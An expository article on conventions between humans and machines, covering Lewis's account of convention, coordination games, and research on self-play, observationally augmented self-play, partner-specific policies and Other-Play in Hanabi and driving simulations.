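# Conventions between humans and machines

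## What a convention is

A convention is one of several workable solutions to a recurring coordination problem, and people keep to it because each expects the others to do so. In a coordination problem, each party does best by matching or fitting what the others do, and there is more than one way to do this. Money, language and the side of the road people drive on are the standard examples of conventions. Machines have begun to take part in such arrangements. Driverless cars share crossings with pedestrians, chat models and their users settle on short names for things, and card-playing programs exchange hints with human partners.

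The simplest case needs only two drivers. They meet on a narrow road with no marked sides and no traffic law, and each can keep to the right or to the left. If both keep to the same side they pass, and otherwise they end up nose to nose. Score a pass as 1 for each driver and a failure as 0, and put the first driver's payoff first in each cell:

| | Second driver keeps right | Second driver keeps left |
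|---|---|---|
| First driver keeps right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First driver keeps left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Both drivers keeping right is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched to the left alone would get a payoff of 0 instead of 1. Both drivers keeping left is another, for the same reason.

The drivers cannot reach either equilibrium by reasoning from the table alone. If the first driver thinks the second will keep right with probability p, keeping right has an expected payoff of p and keeping left has 1 − p, so right is the better choice exactly when p is above one half. But the table gives no value for p. Swapping "left" and "right" leaves the table unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for keeping right supports keeping left equally well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's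 *Convention* (2007), under John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general theory of how rational players select among equilibria, each player in a game of this shape should randomise. If each driver tosses a fair coin, they pass each other half the time.

Thinking harder about the other driver does not help much either. As the philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969), to predict your choice I have to reconstruct your reasoning, which includes your reconstruction of mine, and so on. However many layers we add, one of us still needs an expectation that this reasoning does not supply. How firm the expectation must be depends on the stakes. In one of Lewis's tables, matching on the first option yields 3, matching on the second yields 1, choosing the first while the partner chooses the second loses 26, and the opposite mismatch yields nothing. If p is the probability that the partner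 chooses the first option, choosing it is worthwhile only if 3p − 26(1 − p) exceeds 1 − p, which requires p to be above 0.9. A player who is 80 per cent sure that the partner will choose the first option should therefore settle for the worse equilibrium.

Lewis found that the expectation can come from agreement, salience or precedent. An option is salient if it stands out in a way each party expects the other to notice. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would meet a friend in New York without arranging it beforehand, most answered noon at Grand Central Station. Precedent comes from past experience. Someone who has driven around the United States and seen nearly everyone keep right can infer that an approaching driver has seen the same, even if the two have never seen any of the same cars.

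Precedent can be ambiguous, which matters for conventions with machines. Suppose I telephoned you yesterday, the line dropped, and I called back. Today you telephone me and the line drops again. The precedent could mean that I should call back, because I did yesterday, or that you should, because you made the original call. Lewis's answer was that people mostly notice the same analogies and ignore the rest. The economist Robert Sugden argued, against theories in which players simply learn from experience, that two learners with identical histories can extend them differently, so they need shared standards about which patterns carry forward. It is fairly safe to assume that two people of similar upbringing share such standards, but for a person and a program the assumption needs checking.

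### Lewis's definition and his account of signals

The 1969 definition applies to a regularity in the behaviour of a population in some recurring situation. In the wording that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, it has five clauses, here put into plainer words and applied to the road:

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity. All drivers keep right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
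3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. All the drivers want to pass, and none much minds on which side.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, so long as all but one already do. If the rest keep right, each driver wants to keep right too, and also wants the last straggler to do so.
5. Some other regularity, incompatible with the first, would have won the same conditional preference. Keeping left would have served.

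The population must also have common knowledge that the clauses hold, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions.

The fourth clause is stricter than the condition for an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody would gain by departing from the practice alone. Under the fourth clause, nobody may want anyone else to depart either. Sugden gives the example of two sides contesting an object. Each can fight or give way, and the settled practice is that whoever already holds the object keeps it. The practice is stable, yet each side would prefer that the other always gave way. Sugden counts it as a convention and drops the fourth clause. People cutting in front of driverless cars may be closer to this case than to that of the two drivers.

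Lewis extended the analysis to signals, which are acts or displays whose meaning depends on sender and receiver treating them the same way. In his example from the American Revolution, the sexton of a Boston church sees how the British troops are coming and hangs lanterns in the belfry, and Paul Revere sees the lanterns and raises the defence. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, represent this with the same payoff table as the drivers' choice. The sexton can use one lantern for land and two for sea, or the reverse, and Revere can read them either way. If their schemes match, both score 1, and if not, both score 0. A single lantern gets its meaning only from when the sexton hangs it and what Revere does on seeing it, each of which makes sense given the other.

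Lepore and Stone also point out that this notion of meaning is coarse. It does not distinguish "the British are coming by land" from "prepare the land defences", because both go with the same lantern and the same response. A lamp on a driverless car would raise the same difficulty. "This car is stopping" and "you may cross now" could produce identical behaviour in pedestrians, though the difference would matter legally. In 1975 Lewis loosened the definition for ordinary language. In place of the fourth clause, he required only that the expectation that others will conform give everyone a good reason to conform, which could be a reason to believe something or a reason to act.

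### Laws, moral norms, task rules and habits

Some regularities on the road come from law rather than convention. In Bainbridge Review's *How to handle simultaneous left turns* (2026), a reader asks how two cars that meet at an intersection, both turning left, should get around each other. The columnist replies that the most important thing is for both drivers to do the same thing, but adds that the law supplies a right answer anyway. A law holds because an authority made it, and it stays in force even when many people ignore it, whereas a convention that everyone ignored would no longer exist. The two often overlap, as when a state writes the customary side of the road into its traffic code.

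A moral norm gives people a reason to act regardless of what others do. A driver who sees a child in the road ought to brake whether or not other drivers would. Conventions can acquire some of this force. Lewis argued that they tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one acts against what others expect and want, and those others respond with reproach or distrust. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thought this claim too weak. In her example, a social circle still holds that guests should send thank-you notes after a dinner party, though hardly anyone does. Many people would call that a convention, but Lewis's 1969 definition excludes it.

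Other regularities come from the task itself. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of four levers and score only if they choose the same one and it carries a prize. In one version, only one lever carries a prize, so any competent pair ends up pulling it. In another, two levers carry prizes, and a pair that settles on the left-hand one has formed a convention. If many unrelated pairs all do the same thing, the task probably forces it.

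A habit can be widespread even when nobody's choice to follow it depends on what others do. For example, people learn from their parents to loosen a stuck jar lid in hot water. They keep doing it because it works, and it would work just as well if nobody else did it.

Conventions also differ in scope. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines a convention's scope as the set of individuals who reproduce it, which may be a whole society or just two people. A convention that holds only within a single pair, and that a stranger would not know, is called partner-specific.

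### How a machine comes to have one

Most of the machines in this research are learning agents. A learning agent has a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. Reinforcement learning is one way to produce a policy. The agent acts by trial and error, and training adjusts the policy to increase a numerical reward. For the two drivers, the reward could be the payoff in the table.

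The agent needs partners to practise with, and the easiest to supply are copies of itself or agents training alongside it. Training with such partners is called self-play. Suppose that early in training the copies keep right slightly more than half the time. Keeping right then scores slightly better than keeping left, so training makes it more frequent, which increases its advantage, until every copy keeps right. A second run of the same program may end with every copy keeping left. Agents from either run score a perfect 1 with their own copies. Cross-play means testing an agent with partners that were trained separately, and a right-keeping agent paired with a left-keeping one scores 0. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, found this split in a simulated traffic game. They warn that self-driving cars could learn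 to avoid every crash in a virtual world and still keep to the wrong side of the road in the society they enter.

Self-play became known for its success in games like Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In two-player games of this type, the equilibria are interchangeable, and Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that an agent that has fully converged on one of them is safe against any opponent. In coordination problems, however, an agent can find a good equilibrium and still fail with everyone who found a different one.

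### Which clauses a machine can meet

Conformity is easy to establish, since anyone can watch what the machine does. An alternative is, if anything, easier to show for machines than for people, because a researcher can repeat the training and see whether a different regularity results. Whether a machine has preferences is more debatable. A designer can give it a reward function that ranks outcomes much as its human partners do, which is enough for the third and fourth clauses but doesn't settle whether the machine wants anything.

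Some philosophers would object to the remaining two conditions, expectation and common knowledge. Lepore and Stone consider the waggle dance, by which honeybees signal the distance and direction of nectar. The dance solves a coordination problem, and bees might have evolved a different one. They conclude that it still does not fit Lewis's account, because an individual bee has little choice in how it acts and we need not attribute to it any expectations about other bees. A convention in Lewis's sense requires agents who have learned or negotiated one pattern when they could have had another, and who know things about one another.

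A learning agent, unlike the bee, learned its pattern and could have learned a different one, but it may still lack the expectation. One reply is that a stable disposition to predict the partner and respond to the prediction serves the same function. Game theorists have a simple model of such a disposition, called fictitious play. The player counts how often the partner has taken each action, treats the frequencies as probabilities, and picks the best response. After meeting eight drivers on the right and two on the left, it puts p at 0.8 and keeps right. In Lewis's high-stakes table, where p must reach 0.9, the same count would lead the player to hold back. A few lines of code can do this without any beliefs about anyone's mind. But the method treats the partner as a fixed source of actions, so it misses what a person would notice, such as a partner who is adapting in turn or simply alternating.

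Several philosophers have weakened the mental requirements for reasons unconnected with machines. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Its members know of no alternative, yet their language is surely conventional. Ruth Millikan, in *Language Conventions Made Simple*, goes further and keeps only two conditions. People must reproduce the pattern from earlier instances, and it must spread partly through the weight of precedent, whatever its intrinsic merits. Neither condition requires reasoning. A program that learned from recordings of human drivers to keep right, and would have kept left if they had, seems to meet both.

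Common knowledge is demanding even for people. Lewis doubted that anyone often has expectations above about the fourth order, and later critics attacked the common-knowledge clause of his definition outright. Experiments with people do not settle how much reasoning conventions take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Justin Bruner and colleagues, in which small groups playing signalling games behaved much as a simple evolutionary model predicts. It also cites work by Robert Hawkins and colleagues, whose model of people inferring what their partners mean accounts for wordings tailored to one listener. People may well both adapt without much reasoning and infer what their partners mean.

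The weaker reading is therefore defensible, but it should not be so weak that any fixed behaviour counts as following a convention. Suppose a driving policy has finished training and keeps right whatever oncoming cars do. It depended on other drivers only during training, so it now looks more like the jar-opener than like a party to a convention. A policy that adjusts to other drivers, and would change sides if they did, has a better claim to be a party to one. Researchers can test for this difference by observing behaviour, without first settling whether machines have minds.

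### Hanabi

Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for artificial intelligence. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points.

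On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all the partner's cards that match it. Each hint uses a token, and the pair starts with eight. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a played card does not come next in its colour's stack, the pair loses one of its three lives. Under the published rules, losing all three ends the game with a score of zero. Much of the earlier research instead counted the cards played up to that point, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

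Tokens are too scarce for players to spell everything out. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a whole game, while each of the 25 cards it wants to play has both a colour and a rank. Players therefore have to convey more with a hint than its literal meaning. Suppose your partner points to one of your cards and tells you it is red. You have literally learned only its colour, but you might reason that your partner would hardly have used a token on a useless card, and play it. But players also use hints to protect the last copy of a card, and playing that card too early loses both a life and the card. "Red" can mean "play this" or "keep this", and the rules of the game don't specify which.

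Some agreed meanings have no connection with what the hint states. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) describes how an arbitrary colour could stand for an arbitrary position in the partner's hand, so that naming the colour marks the card in that position as playable. Shih and colleagues cite a convention that emerged among trained agents, in which a hint of red or yellow meant that the partner's newest card was playable, though a partner who didn't know the convention would understand the hint only as a colour. Bard and colleagues observe that players are even in equilibrium when they send no deliberate messages and ignore each other's hints, because nobody gains by starting to signal to a partner who ignores hints.

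Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much people rely on the unstated part of a hint. For every card a person played in 425 games from a public online site, they computed the chance that it would fail given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. The site's community publishes its own system of conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. The gap also doesn't prove that a pair shares a convention, since a partner who merely tends to hint at playable cards would produce a gap too.

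## Theory of how a learner joins an existing convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed letting an agent briefly observe the group it will join, to keep self-play from leading it to the wrong equilibrium. The agent can practise indefinitely in a simulator and also has a few records of the group's behaviour. Each record pairs a state (a situation an agent can be in) with the action one member took there. If the group is in equilibrium, the records may be enough to identify that equilibrium, though they are far too few to copy a whole policy from.

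Lerer and Peysakhovich call two equilibria incompatible if combining one player's strategy from the first with the other players' strategies from the second does not give an equilibrium. Keeping right and keeping left are incompatible, for example. In a very small game, the agent could list every equilibrium and pick the one that makes the records most probable. Larger games have too many equilibria to list, so they used the records to guide learning instead.

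### How one record can change the outcome

The theorem is about a simple learning process called best-response dynamics. Two players each start with some policy, then take turns replacing it with the best response to the other's current policy. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which this process leads to that equilibrium.

Suppose the first of our two drivers starts on the left, the second starts on the right, and the first driver updates before the second. The best reply to a driver on the right is to keep right, so the first driver switches, and then neither has a reason to change. Now suppose the group that the agent will join keeps left, and the agent has a single record, of someone in the second driver's position keeping left. The method overwrites the starting policies wherever a record exists, so both drivers start on the left, which is already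 an equilibrium, and they stay there.

The table gives the side on which play settles from each of the four starting points, with the first driver always updating first.

| Start (first driver, second driver) | No record | Record of the second driver keeping left | Record of the first driver keeping left |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | left | left | left |
| left, right | right | left | right |
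| right, left | left | left | left |
| right, right | right | left | right |

Without a record, two of the four starting points lead to the left. With a record of the second driver, all four do. A record of the first driver changes nothing, because the first driver replaces its starting policy straight away.

The theorem generalises this pattern to games in which best-response dynamics always converge and which meet a condition called strategic complements. In these games, records drawn from an equilibrium never shrink its basin of attraction, and the record of at least one state enlarges it.

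The condition depends on how close a policy is to a convention. Policy A is at least as close to a convention as policy B if, in every state, A does either what B does or what the convention prescribes. A game has strategic complements if, whenever one player's policy moves closer to a convention, the partner's best reply also moves closer, or at least no further away. Some games don't have this property. For example, an oncoming driver might have switched to the left on straight roads but still keep right on bends, and so cross the road at every bend. The best reply might then be to stop, which neither convention prescribes.

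The proof has two steps. The first shows that a starting point in the basin, meaning one from which play reaches the group's convention, stays in the basin when part of it is overwritten with the group's own actions. The new starting point is at least as close to the convention as the old one, so by the condition the best reply to it is at least as close as before, and the same holds for every later reply. Since the old sequence ended exactly at the convention, the new one does too. The second step takes a starting point outside the basin and overwrites its states one by one until the whole policy is the group's. The policy begins outside the basin and finishes inside, so at least one of these changes must move it from outside to inside. A record of the group's action in that state enlarges the basin.

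This guarantee covers only direction. It doesn't identify the useful state in advance or give the number of records an agent needs, and it assumes that two players take turns and choose exact best replies.

### From the theorem to a training method

With a neural network, there is no obvious way to set the policy in a few chosen states before training, because what the network does in one state depends on what it has learned about the others. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore applied the records during training. In their method, observationally augmented self-play, each agent adjusts its policy to increase

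expected reward + λ × the sum, over the records for that agent's position, of log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action a in state s. A policy that gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9 loses about 0.1 on that record, and one that gives it 0.1 loses about 2.3. The weight λ sets how much imitation counts against reward. With λ at zero this is ordinary self-play, and without the reward term it is pure imitation.

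Forcing agents to match the records can backfire, as a footnote in the paper illustrates. Five agents each choose A or B, and each earns one point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Without constraints, the only stable outcomes are all A and all B. Suppose the group's convention is A, and training forces one agent to play A because a record shows someone doing so. The other four can still settle on B. Each of them matches three others and would match only one by switching, so none will switch. The fifth would gain four points by joining them, but it must play A. The constraint creates an equilibrium that the original game does not have, in which four of the five agents have learned the wrong convention.

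Using the records only to set the starting point avoids this, because the agents can then abandon the recorded actions. In the training method, the equivalent safeguard is to shrink λ towards zero during training. Lerer and Peysakhovich kept λ at 1 throughout and still got policies that fitted the group, so any extra equilibria were apparently hard to reach in the games they tried.

### Traffic, communication and a stag hunt

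They tested the method in three simulated games, each time against self-play alone and imitation alone.

In the traffic game, ten agents move around a grid towards goals, and each sees only its immediate surroundings and the direction of its goal. An agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal, loses 5 for hitting another agent and loses 0.1 for hitting a wall. Twenty runs of self-play produced the split between left-keeping and right-keeping populations. A newly trained agent then joined nine agents from a finished run. When trained by augmented self-play with 20 records, two for each of the ten positions, the newcomer learned the group's convention and earned nearly as much reward as agents earn among their own training partners. With self-play alone, the side it learned to keep to did not depend on the group's convention. With imitation alone, it performed badly because 20 records were too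 few to learn to drive from.

In the communication game, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal, and a listener has to go there. The speaker can send any of 20 symbols. A pair needs only three symbols, one for each landmark, but can assign them in 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways, and agents from separate self-play runs failed to understand each other. Imitation alone was enough to train a speaker, who only has to match three goals to three symbols. It failed badly for listeners, who also have to learn how to move, unless they had around a thousand records. Augmented self-play trained good listeners with far fewer records.

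The third game is a version of the Stag Hunt, in which two players can gather food safely alone or hunt together for more. On an 8 × 8 grid, stepping on a plant earns an agent 1 point, and stepping on the stag earns each agent 5, but only if both arrive at the same moment. Early in training the partner moves almost at random, so chasing the stag rarely succeeds and both agents learn to gather plants. Self-play did not produce joint hunting in any run. To get hunting partners, the researchers had to train agents with altered rewards that gave nothing for plants and 0.1 points for reaching the stag alone. Given a moderate number of records from these hunters, agents trained under the original rewards often learned to hunt and earned almost as much as two hunters trained together, while imitation alone again fell short.

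The Stag Hunt result is the most informative of the three. In the traffic game, an agent that guessed would join the right convention about half the time. In Stag Hunt, self-play essentially never reached the partner's convention. With the records, the agent could reach it. However, all the partners were artificial agents, so none of the three games shows that the method works with people.

### Two later versions

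*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) relaxed the requirement that records pair each output with the state that produced it. A French driver in England can see that everyone keeps left without knowing what each English driver is looking at. The method adds a third term to the training objective, based on a second network, called a discriminator, that is trained to distinguish the agent's outputs from a collection of the group's unpaired outputs. The term rewards the agent when the discriminator misclassifies its outputs as the group's.

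Knowing only how often the group takes each action rules out many policies. With four equally common states and two actions, there are 16 deterministic policies, but only six use each action half the time. If the group always takes the same action, only one policy is left. But the frequencies can't show which action goes with which state. In a game where a speaker guides a mover to a target, the extra term gave little advantage with no paired records or just one. With two to four, it beat both augmented self-play and imitation. Across three tasks, the new method typically matched the older ones with about half as many paired records. But it needs a large unpaired collection (4,096 outputs in the speaker game). If the collection is too small, the discriminator pushes the agent towards the few actions in that sample.

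In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) applied the combination of self-play and imitation to recorded human driving. They first trained a small imitation policy on the recordings, then ran self-play with a simple reward (+1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a crash or leaving the road) and a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. The penalty applies in every state the agent visits during self-play, including situations missing from the recordings. In 10,000 test scenarios, one simulated car followed the trained policy while the other road users replayed their recorded movements.

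| Training | Human driving data | Scenarios with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% |
| Imitation alone | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation alone | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |

Half an hour of data combined with self-play therefore worked better than 52 days of data alone. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from having learned a convention. The agents with the penalty drove more slowly, taking 64 steps on average to finish a scenario against 38 for the others, and slower cars have more time to avoid a crash. They also left the road more often, in 1.4 per cent of scenarios against 0.6 per cent. The replayed road users cannot react, so the test shows whether a car fits in with recorded human behaviour, but not how people would respond to the car.

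### Separating the task from the partner

These methods prepare an agent for one group, so an agent that works with many partners would have to start again with each, even though much of what it learned is about the task and applies to all of them. Shih and colleagues designed a policy that separates knowledge of the task from knowledge of each partner.

The policy has one task module, shared across partners, and a separate module for each partner. Both are small neural networks. The task module takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action, along with a summary of the state that it passes to the partner module. The partner module outputs its own probabilities, and the policy multiplies the two:

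π(a | s), with partner i = task module's probability of a × partner module i's probability of a ÷ a constant that makes the results sum to 1

In the lever game, if levers 2 and 4 both carry prizes, a good task module gives each a probability of 0.5. If the module for one partner gives 0.9 to lever 2 and 0.1 to lever 4, the products are 0.45 and 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1, so the partner module determines the choice. If only lever 1 carries a prize, the task module puts nearly all its probability there, and the partner module makes almost no difference.

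The multiplication does not guarantee this division of labour, because the partner modules could learn the whole task while the task module learns nothing. Shih and colleagues therefore added a penalty that ties the task module to the average best response. In each state, the penalty is the sum, over all actions, of the absolute difference between the probability the task module gives an action and the average probability the complete policy gives it across partners. Suppose one partner always chooses lever 2 and another always chooses lever 4. The average probability is then 0.5 for each of these levers. A task module that puts all its probability on lever 2 incurs a penalty of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and one that splits its probability evenly between the two levers incurs none.

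A short lemma supports the choice of the average. If the agent's best response to any given partner is always a single definite action, then the average over partners is a sufficient statistic for the distribution of best responses, meaning that it fully describes that distribution in a given state. For example, if the best response is lever 2 for six partners in ten and lever 4 for the other four, the average is 60 per cent lever 2 and 40 per cent lever 4. Without the assumption of definite actions, an average of 50–50 could come either from two opposed groups of partners or from partners who all call for a coin toss. The lemma also assumes that new partners come from the same population as the old ones.

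To work with a new partner, the agent keeps the task module and starts a new partner module. If the task has only one good action, the task module identifies it immediately, and if there are several, it limits the search to those. To learn a new task with old partners, the agent freezes the partner modules and retrains the task module with half of the partners. It can then play the new task with the other half without first practicing it with them.

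The researchers compared this design with a single network shared by all partners, with a modular network that lacked the penalty, and with a standard method for learning to adapt quickly. They used three tasks:

- A lever game with eight levers and four contexts, which are separate rounds with their own prize-carrying levers.
- A block-placing game on a 2 × 2 grid. Only the first player sees the target pattern, and must use moves of the red block to tell the second where the blue one goes. One simulated partner, for example, might take a red block at the top left to mean "blue at the top right".
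- A reduced form of Hanabi with one colour, five cards to play and two cards in each hand.

The version with the penalty generally adapted fastest to new partners in all three games. In the first two, it also did better than the modular network without the penalty when old partners faced a changed task. Hanabi had no such test because it was hard to change the game while keeping the existing conventions usable. The populations were small, with four training partners in Hanabi and as few as three in the block game. The partners were programs, although in one version of the lever game the researchers built them from the choices of human players.

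### Whether choices in different states are linked

Those human choices came from a study of whether people carry conventions from one task to another. Twenty-three pairs played the lever game from separate rooms, seeing each other's choice only after each try. They had five tries in each of three contexts, then moved on to three more. Two of the new contexts had two good levers each. In one, the good levers were the same two as in an earlier context, and 22 of the 23 pairs matched on the first try. In the other, the combination of good levers was new, and only 11 pairs matched on the first try. The pairs evidently reused the choices they had settled on earlier.

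The model behind the modular design allows for this kind of carry-over, but it assumes that a partner's choice in one state carries no information about their choices in others. The study's data contradict this. In the first task, two contexts had two good levers each, and 22 pairs had settled on a lever in both by the fifth try. Twenty of them chose the left-hand good lever in both contexts or the right-hand one in both. If the choices had been unrelated, about 14 would have done so. The habit extended to the context with the new combination of levers, where 19 of 22 pairs ended up on the side they had used before, compared with an expected 12. People seem to have adopted something more like "take the left one" than a separate answer for each context.

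An agent that treats states separately loses information about how a partner's choices in different states are related. Suppose half of all partners go left in every state and half go right in every state. The average in each state is 50–50, which is accurate but doesn't show that a partner who goes left in one state goes left in all of them. An agent that tracked whole conventions, for example by updating a probability for each, could infer from a single observation what its partner would do in every state.

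Conventions in Hanabi are linked in a different way. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, looked for situations in which played cards succeed more often than the hints' literal content would predict. They then stopped trained agents from playing cards in some of those situations, making them take their next-best action instead. Blocking the situations one at a time lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points out of 25, while blocking them all together lowered it by 1.84. When only one situation was blocked, agents made some of the lost plays in the others. The result suggests that a hint's meaning belongs to a system, and that an agent could misjudge that meaning by learning it one state at a time. However, the experiment tested only artificial agents, and it measured how much conventions contribute to the score rather than how well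 one convention predicts another.

### Groups without one fixed convention

Both lines of work also assume that the other side's convention does not change. Lerer and Peysakhovich's records come from a group already in equilibrium, and each of Shih and colleagues' simulated partners has a fixed way of playing.

A real group may use more than one convention. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, collected more than 100,000 two-player Hanabi games from an online community that teaches its own conventions. They describe these conventions as techniques that players learn, combine and adapt, sometimes within a single game and depending on the players' skill. Records from such a community may come from several equilibria, in which case no single equilibrium fits them all. An agent would then need to know who took each action, as well as in which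 state.

The problem is harder when people adapt to the agent while it adapts to them. Suppose two drivers meet repeatedly, one starting on the left and the other on the right, and both switch to the best reply at the same time. They swap sides, fail again and swap back. *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games* (Penna and Viennot, 2016) uses this case to show that best-response dynamics need not converge when players move simultaneously. In the theorem about records, players take turns, which avoids this problem.

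Two drivers who keep switching at the same time can escape the mismatch if each sometimes hesitates. If each reconsiders with probability q on each round, the mismatch ends when exactly one of them switches, which has probability 2q(1 − q). This takes two rounds on average at q = 0.5 and between five and six at q = 0.9, and it never happens at q = 1. In larger networks players must hesitate more. Penna and Viennot proved that play settles reasonably fast if each player's chance of reconsidering is somewhat below one divided by the largest number of neighbours any player has. Gradual learning can help in a similar way. According to *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017), play fails to settle when players adapt quickly in games whose best replies form a cycle, but coordination games converge under the same learning rules. A pair can therefore reach a convention even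 when both learn simultaneously, though it may not be the one the agent had observed.

No learning rule does well with every adaptive partner, however. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) studied a game, repeated forever, in which two players each choose from three or more options and score 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. They considered only forgiving partners, meaning that if the learner settles permanently on one option, its long-run average payoff is the same as if it had chosen that option from the start, whatever happened before. Even so, for any learning algorithm they could construct a forgiving partner with whom it does worse than it would have done by always choosing the best single option.

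The construction exploits the learner's dilemma about when to stop experimenting. If the learner eventually settles on an option, the partner acts at random until the learner has probably settled, then cooperates only on the option the learner was least likely to settle on. If the learner never stops experimenting, the partner predicts how long each trial will last and starts cooperating only after that time has passed. The guaranteed shortfall is about 0.06 points per round with three options and approaches half a point as the number of options grows.

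Nobody would expect a person to behave like this. The partner needs complete knowledge of the learner's algorithm, and against some algorithms it might be impossible to program. But fictitious play, the simple rule of replying to how often the other player has chosen each action, creates a milder version of the difficulty. If the learner has kept right for 100 rounds, a partner using this rule will keep right until the learner has kept left about 100 times. A learner that tries the left for 50 rounds will wrongly conclude that the partner can't change. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that people adapt rationally, so that any change in their behaviour is a sensible reply to some belief about the learner. They leave open which guarantees this would allow.

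Agents that have learned only to follow can also get stuck when paired with another follower. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) describes this in a simulated manufacturing task, where each agent kept making non-committal moves while it waited for the other to choose a way of building the object. In a version where every convention earned the same reward, one type of agent trained only with fixed partners scored 74 per cent of the maximum with such partners but 8 per cent with partners who could adapt. Deadlock is not inevitable, since another type fell only from 90 to 83 per cent.

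To remedy this, they included training partners that could follow only some conventions. The resulting agents learned to try out a better convention for a few rounds and to give way if the partner did not follow. When some conventions were worth more than others, this lowered performance by up to 5 per cent with fixed partners and raised it by 10 to 50 per cent with adaptive ones. The adaptive partners were again programs, similar to those the agents had trained with. A person might interpret the few rounds of probing as a mistake or as stubbornness.

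## Simulations with artificial partners

Observationally augmented self-play needs a few records of the group the agent will join. Without such records, a designer can train the agent to avoid arbitrary conventions, so that an unknown partner has little to misunderstand, or train it on many different conventions, in the hope that the partner's is among them or close to one. Researchers have tested both approaches mainly by pairing programs with other programs, and occasionally with people.

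### Other-Play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied zero-shot coordination, in which agents that trained separately must work together at their first meeting without having agreed on anything beforehand. Their simplest example has ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever, and they win its prize only if they choose the same one. The prize is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

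Nothing distinguishes the nine better levers from one another, so two agents that each pick one of them at random will match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. If both pick the odd lever, they earn 0.9 every time. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learn to pick the odd lever, because an agent practising with its own copy can settle on one of the nine and earn the full 1.

Other-Play changes what the agent practises for. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers with the same prize. Write J(π, π′) for the expected reward when one player follows policy π and the other follows π′, and φ(π) for the policy π after relabelling φ. Other-Play looks for the policy that maximises

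the average, over all symmetries φ, of J(π, φ(π))

An agent that always picks lever 3 now has a partner who picks each of the nine better levers equally often, so it scores 1/9 on average. The odd lever has a different prize, so no symmetry swaps it with another lever, and an agent that always picks it scores 0.9.

Other-Play does not help the two drivers on the unmarked road, because swapping left and right is a symmetry of their game. A driver who keeps right with probability p safely passes an identical copy with probability p² + (1 − p)² and a relabelled copy with probability 2p(1 − p). These probabilities add up to 1, so their average is one half for any p. Other-Play can help only in games that contain something like the odd lever.

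In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable. Hu and colleagues therefore had each agent see every training game through its own random recolouring, which prevents a pair from agreeing that red means one thing and blue another. They trained 12 agents by each method and paired them up:

| Training | Average score with own copy | Average score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
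| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The card-prediction task, in which agents learn to predict whether their own cards are playable, helped slightly more on its own than Other-Play did. The task rewards agents for relying on what hints literally reveal.

Recolouring also leaves some private codes intact. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Recolouring does not change this code because it treats all colours alike, and another training run could just as well settle on a different card. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved that separate runs may choose different policies whenever several incompatible ones maximise the Other-Play objective. They added a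 tie-breaking rule and proved that the result is optimal for agents that share an algorithm but no labels. However, they noted that zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, and concluded that this formal problem does not capture the aims of zero-shot coordination.

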